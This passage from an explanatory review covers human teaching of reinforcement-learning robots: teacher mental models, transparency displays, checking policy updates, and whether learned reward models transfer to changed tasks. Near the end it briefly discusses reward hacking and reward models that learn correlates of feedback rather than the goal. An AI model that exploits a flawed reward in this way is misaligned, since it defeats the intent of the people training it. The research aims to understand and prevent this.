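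After each clip, the same 34 people also said how they would help the robot learn better. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) sorted the 204 answers into a framework called TOSS (triggers, objectives, signals and strategies). In the simplest case, something the robot does (the trigger) prompts the teacher to step in, and the teacher has a change in mind (the objective) and chooses a way to communicate it (the signal). The strategy is the teacher's overall approach.

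A trigger could be a one-off slip or a persistent pattern. People compared what the robot did with what the task required and with how it had behaved earlier. The second comparison fits the finding by MacGlashan's group that people reward an action more when it improves on the learner's past behaviour.

Many of the signals people suggested were familiar, such as praise, corrections and demonstrations. Sometimes people deliberately held back, to let the robot explore or because they thought it had mastered the task. They also wanted to give the robot information, such as a map of the room, which the cleaning robot's table of action values cannot store.

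Some people wanted to redesign the robot or make the task easier instead of coaching. They wanted to add a sensor for large objects or a gripper for the medicine, or to remove some of the vases. One person thought that the robot "needs to be programmed to learn from its mistakes", which both robots were already doing. This wrong belief about the learner led the person to suggest help it didn't need.

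These were only suggestions, though, and nobody in the study taught a robot. Proposing a new sensor in a questionnaire takes little effort. If people had taught a live robot, they might have dropped their bad ideas, as Sophie's teachers did. One investigator did most of the sorting and other researchers reviewed it, so another team might have drawn the categories differently.

### Having the information and not using it

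A teacher can also give unsuitable help because they haven't thought about the learner. Harootonian and colleagues designed a task to find out how often this happens. A learner collects points by moving down a diagram of connected circles. It knows only some of the connections and takes the best route it knows. The teacher sees the whole diagram and one route the learner has taken, and can reveal one connection to the learner.

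In a worked example from the instructions, the learner passes through circles worth 2, 1 and 1 and earns 4 points. From the second of those circles, another connection leads to a circle worth 3. The learner would have used that connection if it had known about it, so the teacher can infer that it didn't. Revealing the connection raises the learner's score to 6.

A teacher can skip this reasoning and reveal the connection between the circles with the highest numbers. This gives the same answer in the example, but in other diagrams the teacher would reveal a connection that helps the learner little. The best connection to reveal depends on what the learner is missing, so the first step of the opacity argument holds in this task.

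Harootonian, Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, found that some people's choices fitted the full reasoning, while others' fitted a shortcut. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, add that the human scores formed two clusters, and that the reasoners scored higher. People who had practised on diagrams where the shortcut worked did worse afterwards on diagrams where it failed.

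People taught better when, before choosing, they had to mark three connections that the learner probably didn't know. The improvement lasted after the researchers removed this step, even though people had received no new information about the learner. At least in this task, some of the poor teaching happened because people avoided mental effort, not because the learner was opaque.

People can take into account what learners believe. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners’ beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned the brains of 28 people as they chose examples for learners. They found that teachers represent learners' beliefs in brain regions associated with thinking about other minds. But this takes effort, and a person giving feedback to a robot every half second may not have time for it.

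### Telling teachers about their mistakes

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to measure teachers' wrong beliefs during teaching and tell the teachers about them. Their 150 participants taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle like Sudoku, using tokens of different shapes, colours and sizes. On each turn, a participant showed the robot three tokens and typed, in up to ten words, what they meant to teach. The robot learned only from the tokens, so three blue ones, for example, taught it the concept "blue" whatever the person had typed.

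A language model matched the typed intention to the robot's list of concepts, and a program calculated

mismatch = 1 − (number of concepts both intended and learned) / (number of concepts learned)

The mismatch was 1 if the robot learned nothing. It was also 1 if someone meant to teach "large" but showed three small tokens, and the robot learned only "small".

The formula does not count concepts that the person tried and failed to teach. Suppose someone wants to teach that both shapes and colours must differ, but shows two circles and a square in three different colours. The robot learns only the rule about colours. The person intended everything the robot learned, so the formula gives 0, a perfect match. Yet Richter and colleagues give 0.5 for this case in their worked example, the result of dividing by the number of intended concepts instead.

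Three groups of 50 people each had 25 turns to teach the robot 13 concepts. People who received feedback based on the mismatch score taught an average of 10.52 concepts. Those who heard only whether the robot had learned something taught 9.54, and those who got neither kind of feedback taught 8.88. The difference between mismatch feedback and no feedback is convincing (p = 0.003). The difference between the two kinds of feedback barely reached significance in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A standard two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. So it remains uncertain whether feedback that takes people's intentions into account helps much more than just telling them whether the robot has learned something.

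The people who taught best didn't think they understood the robot any better than the other groups did. They rated the accuracy of their mental model at 2.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. Richter and colleagues suggest that the feedback kept people from pursuing a wrong strategy but didn't give them an explicit understanding of the robot. If so, a teacher can improve without acquiring an accurate mental model. But people can misjudge their own understanding, and this robot, unlike a reinforcement learner, learned each concept from a single example.

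### The dog trainers' estimates

The results from the dog-training game seem to contradict the opacity complaint. In the 2015 experiment in which 37 people trained one dog over eight days, Ho and colleagues also asked them about the dog's ability and its improvement between days. The researchers had preset the dog's skill for the first seven days as the chance that it would deliberately take the best step instead of choosing at random. This chance was 0% on the first two days, then 55%, 90%, 90%, 100% and 100%. People's ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with its preset skill.

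That is less impressive than it sounds, because the dog's skill never fell. Someone who never looked at the dog and raised their rating by one point a day would have achieved a correlation of 0.92. The ratings of improvement are better evidence, because someone who just expected steady progress would have given the same rating every day. The dog's skill actually rose sharply on days 3 and 4 and then changed very little, and people's ratings of its improvement had an average correlation of 0.85 with the actual changes.

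So people can judge how well a learner is doing from its behaviour, at least on a board of nine tiles where each step is plainly right or wrong. But the same people were mistaken about why the dog improved. It followed a script and ignored their feedback, yet every one of them rated it at least somewhat responsive, with an average of 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The mistake is understandable, since the researchers had told them they were training it. But it shows that a teacher can judge a learner's performance accurately and still be wrong about whether their teaching has any effect.

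How much a teacher can work out about what a learner knows seems to depend on both the task and the learner. The dog had no hidden estimates, so its behaviour fully showed its skill. Sophie's kitchen had thousands of states, and what Sophie learned in one might not show until much later. The learner in the circle diagrams never explored, so a missed opportunity revealed a gap in its knowledge, but a robot that sometimes moves at random may miss an opportunity it knows about. Deep networks are probably harder still to judge, because training on one situation can change what they do in others that the teacher isn't watching.

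### Does the teacher need to know?

Some learners can use feedback from a teacher who doesn't know how they work. A teacher can give advice, judge the latest move for TAMER or Advise, or compare two recorded trips without knowing the learner's estimates. COACH requires the teacher to keep track of the learner's behaviour, but not the estimates behind it. The dog trainers kept track of behaviour fairly well.

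This reply works for much of the feedback people give, but teachers act on their beliefs about the learner even when the algorithm is designed not to depend on them, as MacGlashan's participants and Sophie's teachers did.

Teachers also have to decide when to stop teaching. Watching a few trips may be enough to tell whether the robot can do its present task. But a teacher can't tell from those trips whether it has learned "go right" or "go towards the dock", so even one who judges its present skill perfectly won't know whether it needs another lesson before someone moves the dock to the other end.

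## Showing the teacher what the agent has learned

If teachers can't tell from a learner's behaviour what it knows, a designer can give the learner a way to show them. Transparency towards a teacher means any display or behaviour, beyond performing the task, that shows the teacher what the learner has learned or how it makes decisions. Examples include a glance, a chart on a screen or a recording of a trip.

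Displays differ in what they reveal. Take the two robots that a teacher led straight to the dock, one of them 4 times and the other 100 times. This is what a teacher could see when each robot stands in cell 1:

| What the display shows | Robot after 4 trips | Robot after 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| The next action | Right | Right |
| Uncertainty, as the gap between the two estimates | 0.046 | 0.729 |
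| Performance, as the length of a trip | 4 moves | 4 moves |
| An explanation of the decision | Right has the higher estimate | Right has the higher estimate |
| Recent learning, as the average size of the last five errors | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Only the gap between the estimates and the recent errors distinguish the robots.

To be useful, a display also has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the algorithm is doing. People have to understand it, and seeing it has to help them teach better, which doesn't follow from the other two conditions.

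### Looking before acting

Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, gave Sophie, the cake-baking character, a gaze. Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each action whose estimated value was close to the highest. Sophie therefore acted quickly when one action was clearly ahead, but looked at several objects first when several actions were close, which gave the player time to click on one of the objects as guidance.

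This display reflects what the agent has learned fairly well. If "close" means within 0.05, the robot that has made 4 trips would look both ways in cell 1, and the one that has made 100 would look only to the right. But two estimates can also be close because the actions are equally good. If it doesn't matter whether the flour or the eggs go in first, Sophie will keep looking at both, however much it has learned.

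More than 75 people played the game on the web. Thomaz compared the timing of guidance from players who saw the gaze with that from players who could give the same guidance but didn't see the gaze. Sophie never had more than five actions to choose from.

| Share of a player's guidance that came when Sophie had | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer close options | 85% | 79% |
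| Three or more close options | 36% | 48% |

Moments with exactly three options count in both rows, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Without the overlap, the share of guidance that came when Sophie had four or five close options rose from 15% to 21%. Both differences in the table are significant in one-sided tests (p = 0.015 and 0.027), although the second would be just above the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test.

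Thomaz concludes that the gaze helped people match their guidance to Sophie's needs. A simpler explanation is that players had more time to click when Sophie had more options, because each glance made it pause for a second. Without the gaze, the pause was always the same length. A third group, with pauses of varying length but no gaze, would have separated the two explanations. The comparison also covered only the timing of the guidance and didn't test whether Sophie learned faster because of it.

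Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, studied robots that learn people's preferences from demonstrations and can show, at any point, which next action the robot currently estimates to be correct. The researchers analysed the idea mathematically and ran two user studies, one with a virtual character and one with a PR2, a two-armed research robot that signalled with its gaze. They found that the signal can improve both how well people teach and how well they understand what the robot can do.

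Having the robot show its next action suits people who teach by demonstration, because they mainly need to know which parts of the task to show again. If the robot already looks towards the right place, demonstrating that step again adds little. But both corridor robots would give the same signal, so a teacher couldn't tell from it how easily one mistaken scolding would undo the lesson.

Other robots have used their bodies in similar ways. *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Cakmak, 2009) reports that a robot called Junior used transparency to reduce errors. Thomaz also reports that nonverbal signals significantly improved live lessons with Leonardo, a robot with more than 20 motors in its face. Many of Leonardo's signals, however, concerned the conversation. It nodded to confirm that a task had started and leaned forward with a hand to its ear when speech recognition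 failed. Such signals can prevent misunderstandings, but they reveal little about what a reinforcement learner has learned.

### Questions from the learner

A learner can also show what it is unsure of by asking about it. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz tried this in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (2010) with Simon, a humanoid robot that stood at a table of coloured paper shapes. Simon learned concepts from labelled examples, not by reinforcement learning, but the method shows how a question can reflect what a learner knows.

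Suppose the teacher has the concept "red" in mind and shows a small red circle as an example. The concept might be red, small, circle or any combination of these, which makes seven possibilities. The teacher then shows a small green circle and says it isn't an example, which leaves the four possibilities that include red. If the learner asks about a large green square, it learns nothing, because the square fits none of the four. It should ask about a large red circle, which fits "red" and "red circle" but not "small and red" or "small red circle", so either answer halves the list. If the answer is yes, asking about a small red square will show whether the concept is "red" or "red circle".

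Simon's version had 24 shapes, and each concept involved one shape above another, which gave 552 possible arrangements. The "snowman", for instance, was a small circle above a large one. Simon couldn't speak, so it asked questions with gestures. It pointed at the top or bottom shape, looked towards a group of shapes and lit up its ears in a colour. If it pointed at the bottom shape, looked at the small circles and lit up its ears in red, it was asking "Can we put the small red circle here?"

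Simon made these gestures for one group of teachers and also shrugged when it was unsure of an answer. For the other group, it only nodded or shook its head. The researchers didn't tell either group what gestures to expect, so the teachers had to work out what they meant.

In a pilot study, Chao and colleagues saw signs that the robot's questions could make teaching more accurate and efficient. They also saw possible drawbacks for the teachers, and argue that a robot should balance leading the lesson with following it.

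Questions are the most faithful display discussed so far, because the program derives them directly from the possibilities it hasn't ruled out. But a teacher could provide well-chosen examples just by placing whichever shape Simon asked for and labelling the result, without knowing why the examples were useful. A faster lesson therefore wouldn't prove that the teacher had a better mental model of Simon.

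### Two charts for Tetris trainers

*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) compared displaying the agent's uncertainty with displaying its performance. The researchers recruited 70 people, aged 19 to 63 and from more than ten countries, to teach a TAMER learner to play Tetris by pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. Some had a background in artificial intelligence, and at least eight couldn't program. After the researchers excluded people who never started or who logged in with the wrong identity, 51 remained. Participants could train their learner as often as they liked for seven days.

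The control group saw only the game. A second group also saw a bar chart of the learner's uncertainty, and a third saw a similar chart of the number of lines it had cleared in each game.

The researchers calculated uncertainty by comparing the current board with boards on which the trainer had already given feedback. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the three most similar of those boards, then

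U = 0.55 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

For distances of 2, 4 and 10, the uncertainty is 1.1 + 1.2 + 1.5 = 3.8. If the trainer presses a key, the current board joins the list, the three distances become 0, 2 and 4, and the uncertainty falls to 1.2. It falls by the same amount whether the feedback was right or wrong. The chart therefore shows where the trainer has pressed keys, which is only a rough guide to what the learner has yet to learn.

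| | Control | Uncertainty chart | Performance chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Time spent training, compared with control | – | 128% more | 220% more |
| Feedback given, compared with control | – | 390% more | 165% more |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 926.5 | 645.1 | 1,241.8 |

Trainers who saw either chart gave significantly more feedback than the control group. Learners ended up performing best when their trainers saw the performance chart and worst when their trainers saw the uncertainty chart, even though the learners in the uncertainty group received the most feedback. But neither group's score differed significantly from the control group's, even in one-sided tests (p = 0.27 for the performance chart and 0.24 for the uncertainty chart). The paper's abstract states that performance information improved the learners, which is a stronger claim than these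 results support.

To find an explanation, Li and colleagues examined the boards on which people had given feedback. Trainers with the uncertainty chart had given feedback on a wider range of boards, including many with the pieces piled up in the middle, where the researchers think feedback would teach the agent little. Within that group, trainers whose feedback was more focused had agents that played better. The researchers suggest that trainers had tried to reduce the uncertainty bar instead of improving the agent's play, and compare this to the management saying "you get what you measure".

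The performance chart has a different limitation, which is that it needs a measure of performance separate from the teacher's feedback. The researchers could plot the score in Tetris, but a household robot learning where its owners like things has no score apart from their feedback. A chart of the praise it had earned would rise if the owners became more generous, even if the robot had not improved.

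### Explaining a decision

A learner could also explain why it chose one action over another. For the corridor robot, it is hard to make the explanation both faithful and helpful. "I went right because the dock is on the right" is easy to understand but false, because the robot has only a table of numbers for each cell and no information about where the dock is. "Right has the higher estimate in cell 3" is true but doesn't help the teacher much.

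*Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021) tests explanations that go from the teacher to the learner, rather than from the learner to the teacher. A teacher who scolds the robot for going left can also name an action that would have been good ("right would have been good here") or a situation in which going left would have been good ("left would have been good with the dock on your left").

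The learner treats the addition as a second example with positive feedback. Training also pushes apart the neural network's internal representations of the bad case and the good one, so the network is less likely to confuse them.

Karalus and Lindner tested this on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and finding a randomly placed goal on a grid. The method sped up learning, mainly in the early stages. Alternative actions helped more than alternative situations, and they still helped when the researchers made some of the feedback random. Extra correct examples unrelated to the learner's mistake were less useful, but in that condition the researchers also switched off the step that separates the representations, which may explain part of the difference.

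The teacher in all these tests was a program that had already learned the task. Naming a better action gives the learner advice as well as criticism, so the benefit isn't surprising. The tests don't show whether people teach better when the learner explains itself to them.

### Signalling that learning has happened

Hilpert and colleagues designed the Insight signal for people who take exploration or failure as proof that a robot isn't learning. The signal uses the error δ (delta), which is the term in brackets in the Q-learning update. Insight is the average size of the last N errors, whether positive or negative:

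Insight = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_N|) / N

They used N = 5. In the corridor, the last move of the third trip and the four moves of the fourth produce errors of 0.25, 0.091, 0.304, 0.338 and 0.125, so after four trips

Insight = (0.25 + 0.091 + 0.304 + 0.338 + 0.125) / 5 = 0.22

After 100 trips, both the errors and the signal have almost disappeared. A teacher could therefore tell that the first robot is still learning, even though both robots go straight to the dock.

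(Hilpert and colleagues' formula for δ uses the estimate for the action the learner actually takes next, where Q-learning uses the highest estimate. The two are the same on direct trips but can differ when the learner explores.)

They evaluated Insight in simulation, without human teachers. A Q-learning robot practised the cleaning task from their earlier study, with rewards of 0.5 for each patch of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and a penalty of 1 for breaking a vase. Each run lasted 300 trips, and they averaged the results of five runs.

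At first the signal jumped whenever the robot received a reward or a penalty. Later its peak moved back along the route towards the start, as positive estimates do in the corridor. In the run plotted in full, the highest peaks came in the first 2,400 moves, before the robot was visibly earning more reward. The signal continued in shrinking waves after the robot's performance levelled off. So the signal reveals learning that an observer can't see in the robot's behaviour, at least in this task.

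Hilpert and colleagues suggest that teachers could use the signal to decide when to stop. When the signal fades, a robot that is behaving well will gain little from more teaching, but one that is behaving badly needs instruction.

This rule fails if the environment is noisy. Suppose the dock gives a reward of either 0 or 2 with equal probability, instead of always giving 1. A robot with correct estimates and a very small learning rate has nothing left to learn, but every docking still produces an error of about +1 or −1. Any five consecutive moves include one or two dockings, so Insight alternates between 0.2 and 0.4 and averages 0.25. That is higher than the 0.22 for the robot that had just started learning in the ordinary corridor. The signal never fades, so a teacher can't use its fading to judge when the robot has finished learning. Hilpert and colleagues report no test with random rewards.

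The problem is that an error measures surprise rather than learning. The estimate changes by the error multiplied by the learning rate, so a robot whose learning rate was accidentally set to zero would learn nothing but still produce an error of 1 every time it docked. Its teacher would mistake those errors for signs of learning.

A designer could reduce the effect of noise by averaging the errors for each action in each state before removing their signs. The +1s and −1s in the noisy corridor would then mostly cancel out, but the errors from early trips down the ordinary corridor wouldn't, because they are all positive. However, the robot would have to visit each state many times before the average was reliable, which would delay the signal.

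The signal was strongest when the robot broke a vase, and it stayed strong late in training. Hilpert and colleagues compare this to trauma and suggest that it could help a teacher recognise dangerous places. They also explain that the signal stays strong because the robot avoids vases and so rarely updates its estimates for them. With their learning rate of 0.1, a first collision lowers an estimate from 0 to about −0.1, which leaves an error of about 0.9 for the next one. A strong signal at a vase therefore means that the robot still greatly underestimates how bad the collision is, and a teacher would be wrong to take it as a sign that the robot has learned this.

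It is unknown whether people would make that mistake. Hilpert and colleagues say experiments are still needed to establish whether teachers understand the signal and whether it changes how they teach.

### Did the feedback help?

Insight doesn't show whether the learner has improved, because a mistaken scolding can produce as large an error as a useful one. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked whether people can tell when their feedback has improved a policy.

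The researchers analysed data from 280 people recruited online, with an average age of 41. The agent moved around a grid, where it earned points for blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, for stepping in lava and for each move. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent and corrected any actions they disagreed with. A program then chose from a small set of policies that the researchers had trained beforehand, proposing the one that agreed best with all the participant's corrections so far. The researchers told participants that the new policy could be worse than the old one.

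A control group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The other participants watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw the policies on the board where they had given feedback, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

In the control group, which accepted every update automatically, 65% of updates improved the agent's average score over 18 test boards. Accepting everything is therefore a reasonable guess, but it is always wrong about harmful updates. When an update lowered the average score, people who had seen the policies on the familiar board made the right choice 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who had seen the board with the greatest difference (p = 0.0002).

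The familiar board was better for the narrower task of judging updates that improved play on that board. People who had watched that board chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who had watched the board with the greatest difference.

The p-values for these choices are probably too small. Some of the test statistics are too large to have come from one score per participant, so the tests must have treated several choices by the same person as independent. Still, a gap of 31 percentage points on harmful updates is large.

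People's impressions didn't reliably show which display was more useful. Those who watched the familiar board rated their ability to see the effect of their feedback higher (5.06 compared with 4.55). But those who watched the board with the greatest difference ended up with better agents on average than the random-board and control groups. At the end, participants could either let the agent play for a cash bonus or play for it themselves. Those who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who didn't, but only in the greatest-difference group.

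The method has a drawback outside the laboratory. To find the board with the greatest difference, the program used the same scoring rule that the participants had to apply. A program that knows the rule can compare the policies without a person's help. Only the household robot's owners know what they want, so the program would have to select situations some other way. It could look for places where the two policies choose different actions, which requires no score. Solomon and colleagues cite earlier work that highlights such disagreements between agents, but they didn't test this way of selecting situations.

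### Teaching to the display

The main objection to displays is that people will teach to improve whatever number they are shown. Li and colleagues' uncertainty chart is the best-known possible example, since the trainers who saw it gave the most feedback and had the worst learners. They also describe an earlier experiment in which a TAMER learner was designed to choose worse moves whenever its trainer's feedback became sparse. Trainers responded with more frequent feedback, but those learners also did worse than ordinary ones. So a design that draws more feedback doesn't necessarily improve the learner.

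The evidence that trainers were trying to lower the number is weaker. The difference in play could be due to chance, and the researchers developed their explanation after seeing the results. A direct test would give two groups charts that look identical. The first group's bar would fall after any key press, while the second group's would fall only when the feedback made the learner's predictions more accurate. If people give feedback to lower the bar, the first group should give more careless feedback.

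Insight would have the same problem if teachers tried to keep it high. Take a learner with a discount factor of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5. If a teacher gives +1 each time the learner repeats an action, the errors shrink from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and the signal fades. If the teacher alternates between +1 and −1 instead, the errors settle at a size of 1.33, so contradictory feedback would give the teacher the strongest signal.

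One remedy is to display something that careless feedback can't improve. Li and colleagues propose trying other measures of uncertainty and building uncertainty into the learning algorithm. Simon's questions come close to this, because the teacher has to label a particular example, although a wrong label would mislead the robot. Sophie's gaze avoids the problem in another way, since it lasts a few seconds and gives the player no running total to raise or lower.

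Another remedy is to show the teacher behaviour instead of a number, as Solomon and colleagues did. This helps only if the situations shown vary. A teacher who always watches the same corridor can be satisfied with a robot that has learned "go right". The people who watched only the familiar board missed most of the harmful updates. If the designer moves the dock between lessons, the teacher will see the robot go the wrong way and can correct it.

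## What feedback teaches when the task changes

Suppose someone moves the dock from cell 5 to cell 1, and the robot now starts its trips in cell 5. Before the move, its teacher praised it many times for going right. That praise could have meant either "go right" or "go to the dock".

More praise of the same kind would not have distinguished the two rules. Suppose the teacher praises a correct move 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. In the old corridor, going right is correct under both rules, so praise for it is equally probable under both, and even a thousand instances would not change the odds between them. With the dock in cell 1, praising the robot once for going left shifts the odds by a factor of nine in favour of "go to the dock".

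### Three robots and a moved dock

How a robot copes with the move depends on what it has stored. Take three robots that all needed 4 moves in the old corridor:

- The action robot stored a judgement for each move. Right is good in cells 1 to 4, and left is bad.
- The cell robot stored a reward for each cell, which is 1 for cell 5 and 0 for the others. It knows where each move leads, so it can plan a route.
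- The dock robot stored a reward of 1 for reaching the dock. It can see where the dock is, and it can also plan.

The action robot has no judgement for cell 5, because its trips used to end there. It moves at random until it steps into cell 4, where the stored praise sends it back to cell 5. The cell robot keeps pushing against the wall of cell 5, and since each push leaves it in that cell, it counts another reward of 1. At γ = 0.9 these rewards add up to 10, the highest total its stored rewards allow. The dock robot goes left and docks in 4 moves.

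If the dock robot couldn't plan, it would still have the right goal, but it would have to find the dock by trial and error. It could then learn the new route from its own stored reward, without the teacher.

A milder change gives a different result. Suppose the dock stays in cell 5, but an obstacle blocks cell 3 and a side passage leads around it.

| Change | Action robot | Cell robot | Dock robot |
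|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in cell 3 | Pushes against the obstacle | Takes the side passage | Takes the side passage |
| Dock moves to cell 1 | Keeps returning to cell 5 | Stays in cell 5 | Docks in 4 moves |

Blocking the route can therefore show whether a robot has learned more than a list of moves, but it can't distinguish the cell robot from the dock robot.

### Do researchers test for this?

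The complaint that feedback methods ignore transfer rests on three claims: feedback is compatible with more than one goal, learning algorithms attach it to the states and actions of the training task, and researchers mostly evaluate learners in that same task. If these claims are true, a good score shows that the learner can do the training task, but not which goal the teacher conveyed.

There is good support for the claim that feedback does not fully determine the goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a known problem of reward models, because two different reward functions can predict exactly the same human answers. Even exact reward values may not be enough to identify the goal. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes reward models fitted to the true reward in simple grids, using the recorded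 moves of an expert heading for a goal block. The fitted rewards differed significantly from the true one. One model still produced good behaviour when the researchers added a second goal block, although the block distorted its predictions. But the paper also describes a change to the grid after which an agent that followed the learned reward would earn nothing.

The claim about states and actions is true of the simplest versions of TAMER, Advise and COACH. If the states are numbered cells, the teacher's feedback doesn't apply to a cell the robot has never visited. Learners that work from features or images do better because they extend praise to situations that resemble the old ones, but the resemblance can mislead them. A model trained on camera images may treat an empty cell 5 as more similar to the old goal than cell 1 with the dock in it. Kaufmann and colleagues report that current methods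 often learn what correlates with human feedback instead of what causes it.

The remaining claim, about evaluation, is the hardest to check. Kaufmann and colleagues list the usual ways to evaluate a learned reward. Researchers train a policy on it and score that policy with the true reward, estimate the score from recorded data, measure a mathematical distance between the learned and true rewards, or inspect the results by eye. None of these methods requires testing on a changed task. Measuring the distance could in principle identify the cell robot, but only if the comparison included corridors with the dock in a different place.

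In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) make a stronger criticism. They say earlier work mainly examined policies trained alongside the reward model, so researchers had often not checked whether the learned reward could train a new learner, even in the same task. In their experiments it sometimes failed to, and how badly it failed depended on the reward model's design and the recorded behaviour it had learned from.

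The corridor suggests how such a failure can happen. Suppose the teacher mostly compares trips by a robot that already goes right nearly everywhere. The reward model has little information about pushing against the wall of cell 1, and may by chance predict a high reward for it. The trained robot never goes near that wall, so nobody notices the error. A new robot that starts by picking its direction with a coin flip will hit the wall often and may learn to stay there.

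*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results than earlier work, using feedback to correct a faulty reward function. New policies trained from scratch on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But the glucose policy got worse with much longer training. The paper recommends training a new policy for as many steps as the researchers used when correcting the reward, which suggests that the correction is reliable only within limits. The tasks also stayed the same, so the experiments test whether the correction is stable but don't show whether it transfers to new tasks.

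The complaint also applies to the studies of TAMER and Advise, whose Tetris and Pac-Man learners kept playing the games in which people had taught them. It holds for most studies but not all. Exceptions include the work of Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, who scored agents on 18 test boards, and a line of research on reusing reward models.

### Blocking the way to the water

Another exception is *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), in which Knox and Stone examined what robots had learned from live human praise besides a route. They kept only the robots that had reached the water five times within 300 moves in the continuing version of the water maze. At a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of the 23 qualified.

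In one test, each robot started from each of ten cells off the best route and had 100 moves to find the water. Of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 succeeded from every cell, and robots with lower discount factors succeeded less often. Knox and Stone point out that this comparison is confounded because some robots may have visited those cells more often than others during training.

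For the other test, they left the water where it was, put an obstacle on the best route two cells before the water, and again allowed 100 moves.

| Discount factor | Successfully trained robots | Reached the water by another route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

No robot with a discount factor of 0 or 0.7 reached the water. The groups are small, but the difference between the 0.9 and 0.99 groups is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.02).

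A discount factor of 0.9 counts as far-sighted in many tasks, but it did badly here because the water is 19 moves from the start. Praise that far ahead keeps 83% of its value at 0.99 and only 14% at 0.9, so a little praise nearby can easily outweigh praise for reaching the water. At a discount factor of 1, many policies earn an unlimited total reward in a task that never ends, so the learner has no sensible way to rank them.

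It helped that the robots' algorithm had the layout, so they could plan a detour without exploring. The researchers also set the predicted praise for stepping into the blocked cell to zero. Otherwise a robot could have stayed in front of the obstacle, collecting the old praise for each attempt, as the cell robot does at its wall. A reward model that accounts for the next state would not need this correction, because it would have no stored praise for a failed step.

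Knox and Stone conclude that robots with higher discount factors learn about the goal itself. The results support this if "goal" means a place. Their reward model used the robot's cell and its action, but not the position of the water. If they had moved the water to another corner, even the nine successful robots would presumably have gone to the original corner. The experiment couldn't have produced a robot that would follow the water to a new position.

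They also suggest that a robot taught this way might find a better policy than any its trainer knows. The 2013 paper lists this as something far-sighted learning does, but in the longer 2014 version Knox and Stone say only that it has the potential to. The later wording is fairer, since neither test measured whether the robot found a better policy.

### What a far-sighted learner can gain and lose

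Ten of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99 failed to get round the obstacle, so looking ahead does not guarantee success. What a far-sighted robot learns also depends on what the teacher praises. Knox and Stone describe two extremes for a continuing task. At one extreme, the teacher gives +1 at the water and nothing elsewhere, which conveys only the goal. At the other, the teacher gives +1 for every step along the chosen route and −1 for every other step, which conveys only the route, whatever the discount factor. Several trainers described using the second approach.

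Suppose the corridor teacher gives +1 for each step to the right and −1 for each step to the left. A robot that plans ahead at γ = 0.99 learns that going right has high value but learns nothing about the dock. If the dock moves, this robot is no better able to find it than the action robot is.

A designer who wants feedback to stay useful when the task changes faces a trade-off. A short-sighted learner mostly avoids positive cycles, but it can't work out a new route when the old one is blocked. A far-sighted learner might find one if the teacher rewards the goal and the learner can plan well enough to reach it, but the designer then has to keep generous praise from making positive cycles attractive.

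An intermediate discount factor doesn't solve this. In Knox and Stone's simulations with the car on the hill, performance in the continuing task was highest at 0.7, but the advantage over 0 was 8.4 steps per trip and could have been chance (p = 0.25). Performance was especially poor above 0.9. In the maze, robots at 0.7 learned the route about as well as the others, but none of them got past the obstacle. So a discount factor of 0.7 seems to lose the main benefit of looking ahead.

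Short-sighted learning is the sensible choice for a robot that will stay in one corridor. If the owners rearrange the furniture every month, they would have to reteach a short-sighted robot each time, so building one that plans may be worth the trouble.

### Using a reward model again

If a teacher's feedback is stored as a reward model, a designer can use that model to train a new policy for a new task. *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hassani, Hallaji and colleagues, 2024) repeats a common view that a reward function transfers better than a learned policy. The blocked corridor supports this view, because the cell robot gets through and the action robot doesn't. But when the dock moves, a reward model that depends on cell numbers is no more useful than a list of moves.

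Kaufmann and colleagues describe several ways to make reward models easier to reuse. Ren and colleagues trained one on many tasks so that it could adapt to a new task from a few examples, and Hejna and Sadigh designed theirs for the same purpose. Liu and colleagues tried to transfer preferences without any new data from the target task. All of these methods require the tasks to share something the model can represent.

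*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) describes PrefVLM, a system that teaches a simulated robot arm to open and close doors, drawers and windows. PrefVLM gets most of its comparisons from a vision-language model, a neural network that can score how well an image matches a written description. Given the description "Push and close a drawer", the network scores every image in two clips, and the clip with the higher total counts as preferred. These comparisons train an ordinary reward model.

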